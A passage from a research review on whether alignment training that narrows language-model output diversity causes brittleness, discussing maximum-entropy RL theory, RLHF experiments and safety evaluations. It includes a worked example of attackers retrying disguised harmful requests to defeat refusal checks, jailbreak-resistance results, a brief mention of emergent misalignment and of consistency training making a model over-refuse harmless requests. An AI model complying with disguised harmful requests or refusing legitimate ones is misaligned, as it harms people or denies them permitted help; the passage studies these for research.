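However, the variety here is between models. An image classifier gives one label per picture, so it has no output diversity to lose. In the two-strategy example, the closest parallel is a batch of ten collapsed models, five using A and five using B, which look identical until the shift makes half of them fail. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for the behaviour a developer needs and training methods that favour the right strategy, neither of which requires an individual model to give more varied answers.

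### What maximum-entropy training guarantees

The best theoretical support for the case comes from reinforcement learning in robotics and control. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability:

$$J_{MaxEnt}(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t|s_t]\Big].$$

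Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *p* the dynamics (the probabilities of what happens after each action) and *T* the number of steps. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero for a policy that always takes the same action. If the policy chooses evenly between two actions, the entropy is log 2, about 0.69. The coefficient α sets the size of the bonus.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this bonus provides a certain kind of robustness. Their first theorem concerns an adversary who inspects the policy and then changes the reward. It assumes that rewards are finite, the policy gives every action some probability, and α is 1.

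A single decision with finitely many actions shows why it works. Let ℓ(*a*) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action *a*, and give the adversary a budget ε, so that $\log\sum_a e^{\ell(a)}\le\varepsilon$. Then the expected loss is

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,\ell(a)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{e^{\ell(a)}}{\pi(a)}-\mathcal{H}(\pi)\;\le\;\log\sum_a e^{\ell(a)}-\mathcal{H}(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon-\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

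The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm is concave. The adversary can reach the limit by setting ℓ(*a*) = ε + log π(*a*), which lowers the reward most for the policy's most probable actions. The worst-case reward is therefore the expected reward plus the entropy minus ε. Because ε is fixed, the policy that maximises the maximum-entropy objective also maximises the worst-case reward.

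Suppose success in the two-strategy example is worth 1. An adversary needs a budget of log(*e* + 1), about 1.31, to disable one strategy completely. Against an adversary with that budget, the even mixture is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 0.38, while a policy that almost always uses A is guaranteed only −0.31. The difference, 0.69, is the entropy of the even mixture. If the adversary only disables A, the rewards are 0.5 and 0. The guarantees are lower because the same budget also allows more damaging changes.

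The second theorem concerns changes in the dynamics. It requires positive rewards and dynamics of finite entropy, and it replaces the reward in training with a pessimistic version:

$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal{P}}}J_{MaxEnt}(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J_{MaxEnt}(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big),\qquad \bar r=\tfrac{1}{T}\log r+\mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t].$$

A policy that scores well on the pessimistic reward under the training dynamics *p* is guaranteed a minimum score on the true reward under all dynamics in $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$. A corollary gives the same guarantee for the true reward without the entropy bonus. The set $\tilde{\mathcal{P}}$ contains dynamics whose average divergence from *p* stays within a budget, and for discrete actions that budget is at least as large as the policy's total expected entropy. More entropy therefore protects against a wider range of changes. The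 divergence becomes infinite if a change makes a once-possible outcome impossible, so the theorem covers changes that make a route less reliable but not, strictly speaking, changes that close it.

The experiments went further than the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robot arms to push a puck to a goal, then placed a barrier in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often went round it. In a second task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the small displacements of the hole most likely to make it fail. Both policies succeeded with very small displacements, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither succeeded with larger ones.

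Adding random noise to an ordinary policy did not work as well. In a navigation task with forbidden regions, noise helped the ordinary policy get past a new obstacle but also sent the policy into those regions. The maximum-entropy policy behaved predictably near the forbidden regions and varied its route only after passing them. This suggests that raising the sampling temperature may not be equivalent to learning variety in training.

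### Learning several solutions on purpose

An agent can act unpredictably without finding different solutions. In *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), Kumar, Kumar and colleagues trained an agent with a standard maximum-entropy method on a simple navigation task, and nearly all its paths to the goal were straight lines. Eysenbach and Levine found useful robustness only when the entropy coefficient was relatively large, which may explain why their results differ from those of Kumar and colleagues.

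Kumar and colleagues instead rewarded distinct solutions directly. Their method gives a policy a label at the start of each attempt, and a second network predicts the label from the situations the robot reaches. The policy gets a bonus when the label is easy to predict, which makes the solutions more different from each other. It gets this bonus only if its reward is already close to the best achievable, so the method encourages variety only among good solutions.

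They trained five such solutions for each of three simulated robots in unchanged surroundings, then tested them by adding obstacles, pushing on a joint or switching off motors. In each new setting, the robot tried every solution once and kept the best. The method was at least as robust as the maximum-entropy baselines in every comparison. An alternative that added the variety bonus regardless of performance was less consistent.

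The results for a robot whose joint received a push show what the alternatives were worth. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force | Solution 3 | Solution 5 | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −133 | −72 | −72 (solution 5) |
| 300 | −398 | −424 | −223 (solution 1) |
| 500 | −284 | −670 | −284 (solution 3) |
| 900 | −1,425 | −1,283 | −1,238 (solution 2) |

Solution 3 performed worst of the five in training but by far the best under a force of 500, so a developer who kept only the top performer in training would have discarded it. Under the largest force, though, all five did badly, and choosing among them helped little. With large enough changes, every method failed in most of the settings.

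This clearly shows that losing alternatives can matter, but the conditions favour that result. The theory behind the method covers only new environments whose best solution was already nearly optimal in training and behaves the same way in both settings, so it assumes that a useful alternative exists. The robot also receives a score after each attempt, which it uses to choose which solution to keep.

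### Do these guarantees reach language models?

The objective of RLHF is closer to maximum-entropy learning than it looks. Expanding the KL penalty gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})=\mathbb{E}[r+\beta\log\pi_{ref}]+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

which is a maximum-entropy objective with α = β and an adjusted reward. The theorem about changed rewards therefore applies in principle, and it is relevant because a reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want. But the protection shrinks with β. At the value of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, an even choice between two answers improves the worst case by 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035 units of reward. Where a developer uses no KL penalty and no other entropy bonus, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, there is no such protection.

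A bigger obstacle is that the theorems cover a different kind of shift from the one language models usually face. They take a policy's action probabilities as given and consider changes in the reward or in the consequences of actions. For a language model, the change is usually a new prompt, and the theorems imply nothing about how its network will generalise from the prompts it trained on. Eysenbach and Levine distinguish their problem from building agents that transfer to new environments. The theorem about dynamics applies little to a single written reply, where each chosen word is simply added to the text. It applies better to an AI agent, since a website or software tool may stop responding as it did in training.

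Entropy is also a poor measure of semantic diversity, because a model that can phrase one bad plan in a thousand ways has high entropy over words but still has only one plan. The straight-line paths in Kumar and colleagues' navigation task are a physical example of the same problem.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of possible rewards, there is some reward for which maximum-entropy learning finds the most robust policy. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's own action probabilities, so constructing it requires solving the robust problem first. The proof doesn't guarantee that adding an entropy bonus to an existing reward will produce the most robust policy.

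The theory thus makes the hypothesis plausible but does not establish it for language models. The theorem about dynamics also gives only a lower limit on performance. It shows that enough entropy can protect a policy, but a policy with little entropy might be robust for some other reason.

### Can a model recover what it lost?

Whether lost answers can be recovered depends on the method. In the earlier RLHF example with a reward gap of 0.5, resampling would need about 15,000 samples for an even chance of producing the weaker answer once. Changing the prompt can be far more effective.

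Rios-Sialer's one experiment provides an example, although its purpose was to reveal gender bias. Rios-Sialer asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a very short love story about a nurse and collected 201 stories for each version of the prompt. Three other language models judged whether the nurse was male. Male nurses were almost absent from the default stories, which scored an average of 0.017 out of 1, but a few words in the prompt were enough to bring them back. The average rose to 0.867 when Rios-Sialer supplied an opening in which the nurse stood at the altar with "his partner".

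The recovery was incomplete, because in some of the stories with the male opening, the model introduced a new male character and still made the nurse a woman. A default can therefore persist despite an explicit cue. The experiment has no base model for comparison, so it does not show how much of the default came from alignment training. It also does not test distribution shift or safety. It does show that an answer's rarity under one prompt is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to give it. Yun and colleagues' finding that removing the chat template restores variety also supports this.

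A model could always use A when A works and switch to B when A fails, without being prompted differently. It would give the same answer every time it received a given input, so its per-input diversity would be zero, but A's failure would not harm it. Low diversity makes a model brittle only if training has also damaged its ability to recognise the new situation and respond to it. The case for brittleness assumes that these two losses occur together, and of its four claims this one has the least direct support in the theory.

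### Collapse that per-answer scores miss

Before trying a different prompt, a user or developer must notice that something is wrong. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, argues that standard measurements would not reveal a collapse. Bajaj defines evaluation blindness as a failure in which the system's measurements look the same as a healthy system's and no other signal reveals the problem. In mode collapse, the reward rises, the KL divergence stabilizes and each answer scores well on its own. The damage appears only in properties measured across many answers, such as diversity or robustness to paraphrase.

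This is correct about averages. If a grader gives every A answer and every B answer 0.9, a model that uses only A and a model that uses an even mixture both average 0.9, however many scores are collected. But Bajaj distinguishes structural blindness, which no available signal could remove, from incidental blindness, where a suitable measurement exists and nobody has used it. The blindness of per-answer scoring to a collapsed model is incidental, because a developer can easily compute a diversity score from the same answers.

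Bajaj argues for the claim about mode collapse but does not test it with an experiment. The paper's measured result comes from 36 publicly documented AI incidents. In 19 of them, no alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a review or a complaint. The sample includes many kinds of failure, such as invented legal citations and service outages, and favours incidents serious enough to reach courts, regulators or the press. These incidents suggest that monitoring often misses failures, but they do not show how many failures involve a loss of diversity.

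Bajaj also cites *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), which reports one case of collapse in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity score fell to 0.080 and the repeat rate reached 0.60. The diversity measure signaled the problem two weekly measurement windows before accuracy did. This supports Bajaj's point that accuracy can conceal a collapse. It is weaker evidence that collapse is dangerous, since the answers stayed about as correct as before.

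### When the failure is an unsafe one

A language model that helps someone make a weapon may cause harm that no later attempt can undo, whereas a robot that hits a barrier loses reward. Rios-Sialer offers a conjecture that would connect narrowing with such harmful failures. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave maliciously in general. Rios-Sialer suspects that the narrow task activates harmful norms the model learned from human text, and that these norms then draw the model into malicious behaviour on other tasks. Rios-Sialer does not test this, and accepts that pursuing diversity has its own risks, including unpredictability and misalignment.

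The two-strategy example is less favourable to diversity when the strategies are ways of recognising a harmful request. Suppose check A looks at the wording and check B at the likely consequences, and a disguised request gets past only one of them, with an equal chance of either. A model that picks a check at random for each reply will comply half the time, so an attacker who tries four times has a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, whichever check the disguise defeats. A model that always uses A will comply every time if the disguise defeats A and never if it defeats B, so the attacker's overall chance of success is 50%, however many attempts they make.

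With retries, variety therefore helps when one success is enough but hurts when a single failure is. On a single try, the varied model still has the better worst case, since it complies half the time where the collapsed model might always comply, but an attacker will probably try more than once.

In this example, a model that ran both checks on every request and refused if either check flagged it would never comply. It could use the same stock sentence for every refusal, so we couldn't tell from the variety of its replies how many checks it ran.

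## The case that narrowing is harmless, intended or only a symptom

The model that runs both checks and always refuses is close to the goal of safety training, and its answers to harmful requests need hardly any variety. Defenders of uniformity conclude that narrowing is the purpose of the training and that much of the variety it removes was not worth keeping. A second rival view accepts that narrow models may be brittle but attributes both the narrowness and the brittleness to something earlier in training.

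### Uniformity as a goal

Dhingra argues that variation in a model's outputs is neither good nor bad in itself, and that its value depends on what the task is for. The title *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* refers to four contexts:

| Context | Aim | Variety means | Uniformity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic ("madness") | Correct facts and sound reasoning | Hallucination, inconsistency | Reliability |
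| Interactional ("magic") | Usefulness and engagement | Creativity, exploration | Repetition |
| Societal ("sin") | Fair representation | Many groups and views appear | Erasure, stereotyping |
| Safety ("heaven") | Keeping to limits however a user asks | Unsafe exceptions | Robustness |

In the safety context, a model should refuse dangerous requests and also follow the same professional standards every time in medicine, law and finance. Dhingra notes that businesses treat a chatbot's inconsistent answers to the same question as a compliance failure. The framework sorts aims and does not test models, so it explains why a developer would want uniform behavior but does not show that uniform models are safer.

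The argument is simplest for harmful requests. If a model's responses to a harmful request vary, some of them may comply, and an attacker can keep trying, as in the disguised-request example. Even if the model complies only once in 1,000 samples, someone who asks 100 times has an almost 10% chance of getting a harmful answer.

Current models vary in this way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, sampling each request 20 times at four temperatures. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. Many of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because the count includes changes from a refusal to a partial answer and noise in the labelling. The instability was concentrated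 in requests for copyrighted text, where what counts as harm is debatable. Agreement was at least 80% for all 15 requests about self-harm.

Larsen's results also show that a more consistent model is not always safer. Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent of the four models but refused least often, 78.5% of the time. Qwen3-8B refused 92.5% of the time, yet its label changed on more than a quarter of the requests. Labels varied more at higher temperatures, but full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature, possibly because the replies were less coherent. A model that always complied would also be perfectly consistent, so the argument for uniformity applies only to uniform refusal.

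### Variety that moved inside the answer

Outside harmful requests, some of the lost variety was mistakes, as Karouzos and colleagues showed by separating error removal from true narrowing. Some of it may also have moved from across answers to within each answer. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. On 434 questions about controversial topics, the chat model's answers shared more words with one another than the base model's did (a score of 0.36 against 0.17), but they were about eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the chat model presented both sides much more often.

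Suppose a base model, asked the same question five times, answers yes three times and no twice, while a chat model sets out both positions every time. The diversity measures described earlier would show a loss, although each user of the chat model sees more of the debate. Lake and colleagues call variety across answers distributional pluralism and variety within a single answer Overton pluralism.

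To check whether anything useful had disappeared, the researchers used another 50 open-ended questions and asked GPT-4 how fully a chat model's answer covered the content of each base model answer. The content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful.

This is good evidence that a fall in measured diversity can overstate the loss of information, but weaker evidence about robustness. A user can read both sides of a debate in one answer, whereas a model that has to act must choose one plan, and listing options does not help if it always chooses the same one. Llama 2 is also several generations old. Lake and colleagues found that a base model, given suitable examples and hints, could closely imitate a chat model's answers. But to judge brittleness, we need to know whether an aligned model can still produce the useful answers its base model could.

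### Uniform conduct without uniform answers

A developer can want uniform conduct without wanting uniform text. Let *Y* be a model's full answer to a harmful request and *C* its conduct, which is either refusing or complying. The answer determines the conduct, so the entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(Y)=\mathcal{H}(C)+\mathcal{H}(Y|C).$$

Output diversity includes variety in what the model does and variety in how it does it. Reliable refusal eliminates variety in what the model does, but doesn't limit variety in how it refuses.

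Suppose one model always refuses a harmful request, in one of eight equally likely ways. Its entropy is log 8, about 2.08, all from differences in wording and explanation. A second model has one stock refusal and one harmful answer, which it gives 2% of the time. Its entropy is only about 0.10, but all of it comes from whether the model refuses. The less diverse model is the unsafe one, so a total diversity score is a poor guide to safety on such requests.

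Experiments can test whether training can make a model's conduct uniform without changing anything else. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore parts of a prompt that should make no difference. One such part is a jailbreak, text meant to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. One method trained the model to give the same words it had given to the plain request, and the other trained it to match the internal activations, the numbers the network computes, that it had while reading the plain request.

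Both methods made jailbreaks less effective, and copying the words worked better. Irpan and colleagues suspect that copying the words also made the replies less varied, since the activation method produced more explanatory refusals. They base this on reading the replies rather than measuring variety, but it suggests that some ways of making behavior uniform narrow the wording more than others. Nobody has yet shown that a method can provide the stronger protection without the extra narrowing.

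### Narrowing where nobody wanted it

Copying the words also made Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest model Irpan and colleagues trained, refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. They had left out the examples developers normally add to prevent this, and they expect a better data mixture would fix it.

Another side effect, which is harder to fix, is that the training can make models follow correct hints less often too. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models of 2 and 8 billion parameters to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. They compared four methods, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. Before the training, both models followed a hint on more than half of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. Afterwards they followed hints far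 less often, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. When Gupta and colleagues changed the word-copying method so that the target answer depended on whether the hint was right, the main effect was to weaken protection against wrong hints.

This result follows from the objective, which requires identical answers. A model can meet it by ignoring all hints, without judging them. How well the training worked also depended on where the hint appeared. Every hint in training came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. One method was much less sensitive to position on the larger model.

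These experiments concern uniformity across different versions of a question, not across repeated samples of one prompt. They show that training for uniformity can remove a useful response along with a harmful one, but not that a loss of variety across samples causes the damage.

Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version of Olmo 3 lost diversity on all 15 tasks after SFT, including tasks far from any safety concern. One of its steepest losses was 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, where narrow answers may leave out legitimate views. However, Think's SFT data taught reasoning, so the breadth of these losses reflects alignment training in general and can't be attributed to the part that teaches refusal.

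The two sides partly agree. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer objects only to unintended narrowing. Dhingra, who values uniformity for safety, lists some of its effects, including a penalty against African American English that research found in reward models. The two sides still disagree about whether unintended narrowing is itself dangerous or harms only creativity and fairness.

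### Two causal diagrams

The third view is that diversity loss is a symptom. In this common-cause view, some feature of training causes both the loss of diversity and the brittleness, and neither causes the other. Under the brittleness hypothesis, by contrast, the training feature causes the loss of diversity, which in turn causes the brittleness.

Both diagrams predict that narrow models will tend to be brittle. Let *T* be the strength of the training feature, *N* the diversity lost and *F* the extra failures under a distribution shift, and suppose the effects simply add up:

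$$N=10\,T,\qquad F=b\,T+c\,N.$$

Losing diversity causes all of the added failures if *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, and none of them if *b* = 5 and *c* = 0. In both cases, a model that has lost 10 more points of diversity has 5 more points of failures, so we could not distinguish the cases by surveying existing models. We could distinguish them by restoring 10 points of diversity without changing *T*. Failures would then fall by 5 points in the first case and stay the same in the second. In a mixed case, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.2, the survey results would be the same again, but restoring diversity would remove 2 of the 5 points.

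At least three things could plausibly be *T*. Narrow training data can teach a model one way of answering and also leave out the requests it will later fail on. A flawed reward can favour a superficial feature, such as a confident tone, so that answers converge on it and go wrong wherever confidence is misplaced. Excessive optimisation can concentrate probability on a few answers and also damage abilities the model had before. In each case, raising the sampling temperature would make the answers more varied without fixing the model's fault.

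### How fine-tuning can damage what pretraining learned

The best-understood example of such a fault comes from image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Both add a new output layer, called the head, on top of the features the network has already learned. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains the whole network.

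A small example shows how fine-tuning can go wrong. A network with two inputs has the output $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained features and $v$ is the new head. The correct rule is $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has found the right features, $b_1=b_2=1$, and $v$ starts at 0. In all the training examples, $x_2$ happens to be 0.

Linear probing raises *v* to 1, which gives the right answer for every input, familiar or not. Full fine-tuning changes *v* and $b_1$ together but leaves $b_2$ unchanged, because the error signal for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$. If the training steps are very small, $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, and training stops when $v\,b_1=1$, which gives $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. The network now fits every training example perfectly. But when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because training rescaled the head and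 the first feature together and left the second feature at its original scale.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple linear networks, then tested real ones on ten distribution shifts. In one, the networks trained on sketches and were tested on images that included photographs and paintings. In another, they trained on satellite pictures of North America and were tested on pictures of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy.

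| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning did better on familiar images but about 7 points worse on shifted ones. The two exceptions among the ten shifts were test sets built to resemble the training images closely, as the theory predicts. Stopping the training early did not close the gap, even when the researchers used the shifted images to choose the stopping point. The two-step method in the last row did best on average in both conditions. It fits the head first, so full fine-tuning should then change the features less. In the small example, *v* would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so the error would be zero and nothing would change.

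This result supports one part of the common-cause view by showing that training can make a classifier brittle even though a classifier has no output diversity to lose. The cure did not involve diversity either. The result does not show that the same distortion also makes answers less varied. It may transfer poorly to language models, because alignment training normally keeps the model's existing output layer, so the mismatch with a new head does not arise in the same way. The damage also depended on good pretrained features and a large distribution shift.

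### Drift from the starting model

A candidate closer to language models is how far training moves a model from where it started. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of old tasks than SFT does, for similar gains on new ones. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. On a simple task with handwritten digits, the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting followed the same curve for both training methods.

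This partly fits the Olmo 3 results. SFT caused the largest loss of diversity there and causes the most forgetting here, as one would expect if drift caused both. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models, and the Olmo models that skipped SFT also learned much less.

Drift and narrowing are related but distinct. If a starting model gives two answers equally often and training shifts the split to 98 to 2, the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one is about 1.27. If training instead turns a 98-to-2 split into an even one, the divergence is about 0.60, so a model can also drift by becoming more varied. If drift is the underlying problem, restoring variety the starting model had should help, while adding variety it never had might do harm.

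The strength of the link between drift and forgetting is uncertain. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the *RL's Razor* experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning drifts and forgets less than SFT, but the correlation between drift and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets is only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. A larger drift did not always mean more forgetting. Forgetting also differs from brittleness, since a model might keep all its old skills and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of request.

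### A symptom as a warning sign

Even if diversity loss is only a symptom, it may be worth monitoring, because a developer can measure it from ordinary samples before anyone knows which unfamiliar requests the model will receive. Similarly, a developer can measure drift using only data from the new task and get some indication of the losses on old tasks.

Low diversity is a useful warning of brittleness only if it rarely flags sound models. Suppose that 30% of a developer's models are brittle, and that low diversity flags 80% of the brittle models and 40% of the sound ones. A flagged model then has a 46% chance of being brittle, only a moderate reason to worry. The false alarms would come largely from the harmless narrowing that defenders of uniformity describe: reliable refusals, fewer mistakes and several views merged into one answer. If the developer measured variety only among acceptable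 answers, and this cut the false alarms to 10% while still flagging 80% of the brittle models, the chance would rise to 77%. These rates are invented, and no one has published real ones for alignment training.

Low diversity also becomes less useful as a warning sign when developers correct it directly. If they raise the sampling temperature until the diversity score looks normal, the score no longer reflects the training that lowered it, and any brittleness from that training remains.

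### Four disputed questions

The brittleness hypothesis, the defence of uniformity and the common-cause view part on four questions:

1. Do less varied models generalise worse? Both the brittleness hypothesis and the common-cause view expect so.
2. Does uniform safety training fail under distribution shift? The defence of uniformity depends on refusals that carry over to unfamiliar wording, languages and settings.
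3. Does uniformity hide errors from an overseer, even where it causes none?
4. Does restoring diversity change safety? This is the question that separates a cause from a symptom.

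## Do less varied models do worse on unfamiliar inputs?

In a 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF gave less varied answers than one trained with SFT but performed better on unfamiliar inputs. This seems to contradict the prediction that less varied models do worse on such inputs. Later experiments complicate the result, and the answer depends a lot on whether the model gets one attempt or many.

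### RLHF against SFT

Kirk and colleagues used LLaMA 7B, a base model from 2023, for both summarisation and instruction-following. They trained the summarisation model on about 120,000 Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. For instruction-following, they took models that other researchers had trained on machine-written requests and tested them on two unfamiliar sets, the mixed AlpacaEval collection and Sequential Instructions, which contains multi-step requests.

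They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. GPT-4 chose between each model's answer and a reference answer. RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or not. The table compares RLHF with SFT on the generalisation gap and on diversity.

| Task | Generalisation gap | Per-input diversity |
|---|---|---|
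| Summarisation | Similar | Much lower with RLHF |
| Instruction-following | Similar on AlpacaEval, much smaller with RLHF on Sequential Instructions | No meaningful difference |

Kirk and colleagues infer a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but RLHF narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs on one task and reduced diversity on another. In summarisation, the less varied model did better on unfamiliar news articles, but it led by a similar margin on the familiar Reddit posts, so its advantage on news looks like general skill at summarising rather than robustness to unfamiliar inputs.

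The diversity result for instruction-following may be due to poor measurement. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures are suited to short texts, and RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which can distort the scores. The summarisation result depends on who judges the summaries. On a sample of 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while human raters preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. That sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it leaves some doubt that readers would notice RLHF's advantage.

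In further experiments, Kirk and colleagues measured generalisation and diversity on the same task. They trained OPT models, an older family with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on part of the Reddit data and tested them on the rest. In one version, they trained on short posts and tested on long ones. RLHF generalised better than SFT on average, but its summaries were far less varied. At the largest model size, the average embedding distance between summaries of the same post was 0.06 for RLHF and 0.45 for SFT. However, the judge was another reward model, which may make some of the same errors as the ones used in training, and the training and test data differed less than Reddit posts differ from news articles.

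The largest RLHF model barely varied its summary of any one post, but its summaries of different posts differed as much as the largest SFT model's did, with an embedding distance of 0.73 for both. A model can therefore have very low per-input diversity and still respond to differences between inputs.

To test whether the KL penalty could restore diversity, Kirk and colleagues also trained LLaMA with penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Larger penalties generally made the summaries worse and lowered per-input diversity, contrary to the formula for the RLHF optimum. This may be because the formula describes a perfectly trained model and real training stops well short of that. Given these results, researchers cannot assume that raising the penalty will produce a more varied model to test.

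### A follow-up with more methods and a safety task

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared SFT with five preference-tuning methods on two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 7B. Three of these methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, learn from a fixed set of judged answers. The other two, PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF) and GRPO, learn from a reward model's scores of answers that the model produces during training.

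Each of three tasks had a source domain, which supplied the human judgements, and an unfamiliar target domain. The first task went from Reddit posts to news articles, the second from questions for engineers to questions for cooks, and the third from harmful requests about cybercrime to harmful requests about violence or physical harm.

The researchers also tried to reduce the shift by pseudo-labelling. A larger teacher model wrote an answer to each target prompt, and the researchers labelled it as better than the original answer in the training data. Pseudo-labelled models were therefore trained on the target domain, not the source.

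The table gives results for Llama on summarisation. The diversity column shows embedding distance, and the other columns show how often a language model judge preferred Llama's summary to the human reference.

| Training | Diversity | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 0.46 | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 0.31 | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 0.24 | 89.9% | 58.1% |
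| Pseudo-labelled news, GRPO | 0.25 | 87.2% | 80.2% |
| Pseudo-labelled news, DPO | 0.07–0.08 | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Adding DPO to SFT on the same Reddit posts roughly halved output diversity and raised the score on unfamiliar news articles by 22 points. It also widened the generalisation gap from 23.5 to 31.8 points. The less diverse model is more brittle if brittleness is measured by that gap, but it still does much better on the news articles.

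Pseudo-labelling improved the news scores further, but with DPO it also caused a severe collapse in diversity. The model summarised articles about food, a Greek island and football with the same formula, opening with "The article discusses" and then reporting what the author argues or advises. About 10% of summaries from models trained with pseudo-labels followed this pattern, close to the teacher's 10.5%, compared with about 0.2% for models trained on the original Reddit data.

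These models had seen news articles in training, so their scores on news are weak evidence of how they handle unfamiliar inputs. Karouzos and colleagues had the same teacher label Reddit posts instead, to separate the effect of the teacher's skill from that of the subject matter. DPO on the Reddit labels scored 62.9% on news, compared with 78.5% with the news labels. Most of the improvement came from training on news articles, and a tenth of the pseudo-labelled news data gave almost the same result as all of it.

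Reddit was the unfamiliar domain for the pseudo-labelled models. The collapsed DPO model still won 95.8% of comparisons there, more than the DPO model trained on Reddit did. This may partly reflect the judge's preference for the teacher's style, but it suggests that a collapsed model doesn't have to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

With pseudo-labelled news data, GRPO kept about three times as much diversity as DPO and scored about the same on news. DPO's loss of diversity was therefore unnecessary for good performance, but avoiding it did little to improve single answers.

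The generalisation gaps on the cooking questions were near zero, partly because the judge missed that models trained on engineers' answers treated cooking questions as engineering questions. When a cook asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey added flavour, one model explained them mainly as a way to stop fat from smoking or catching fire. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the models trained only on engineers' answers lost 3 to 4 points.

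The safety scores show the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe.

| Model and training | Cybercrime | Violence and physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base model | 38.4% | 32.9% |
| Llama, GRPO on cybercrime judgements | 43.9% | 39.5% |
| Llama, GRPO on pseudo-labelled violence data | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Olmo 3, base model | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| Olmo 3, DPO on cybercrime judgements, no SFT | 55.2% | 58.1% |
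| Olmo 3, KTO on cybercrime judgements, no SFT | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Olmo 3, SFT on pseudo-labelled violence data | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Olmo 3, the same SFT followed by DPO | 74.5% | 63.1% |

Llama remained unsafe even on cybercrime after GRPO training with the cybercrime judgements, so its low score on violence is mostly a failure to learn rather than to generalise. The human judgements recorded which of two answers was safer, and the safer answer can still be harmful. Pseudo-labelling with GRPO cut the rate of flagged responses on violence from 67.1% in the base model to 4.4%. The teacher's safe behaviour also transferred to cybercrime, which this model had not trained on, where the rate fell to 0.2%.

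The last row shows that the training method matters as well as the data. When DPO followed SFT on the same pseudo-labelled data, the share of Olmo's responses on violence that were flagged rose from 4.4% to 36.9%. KTO and ORPO did not cause a similar drop in safety.

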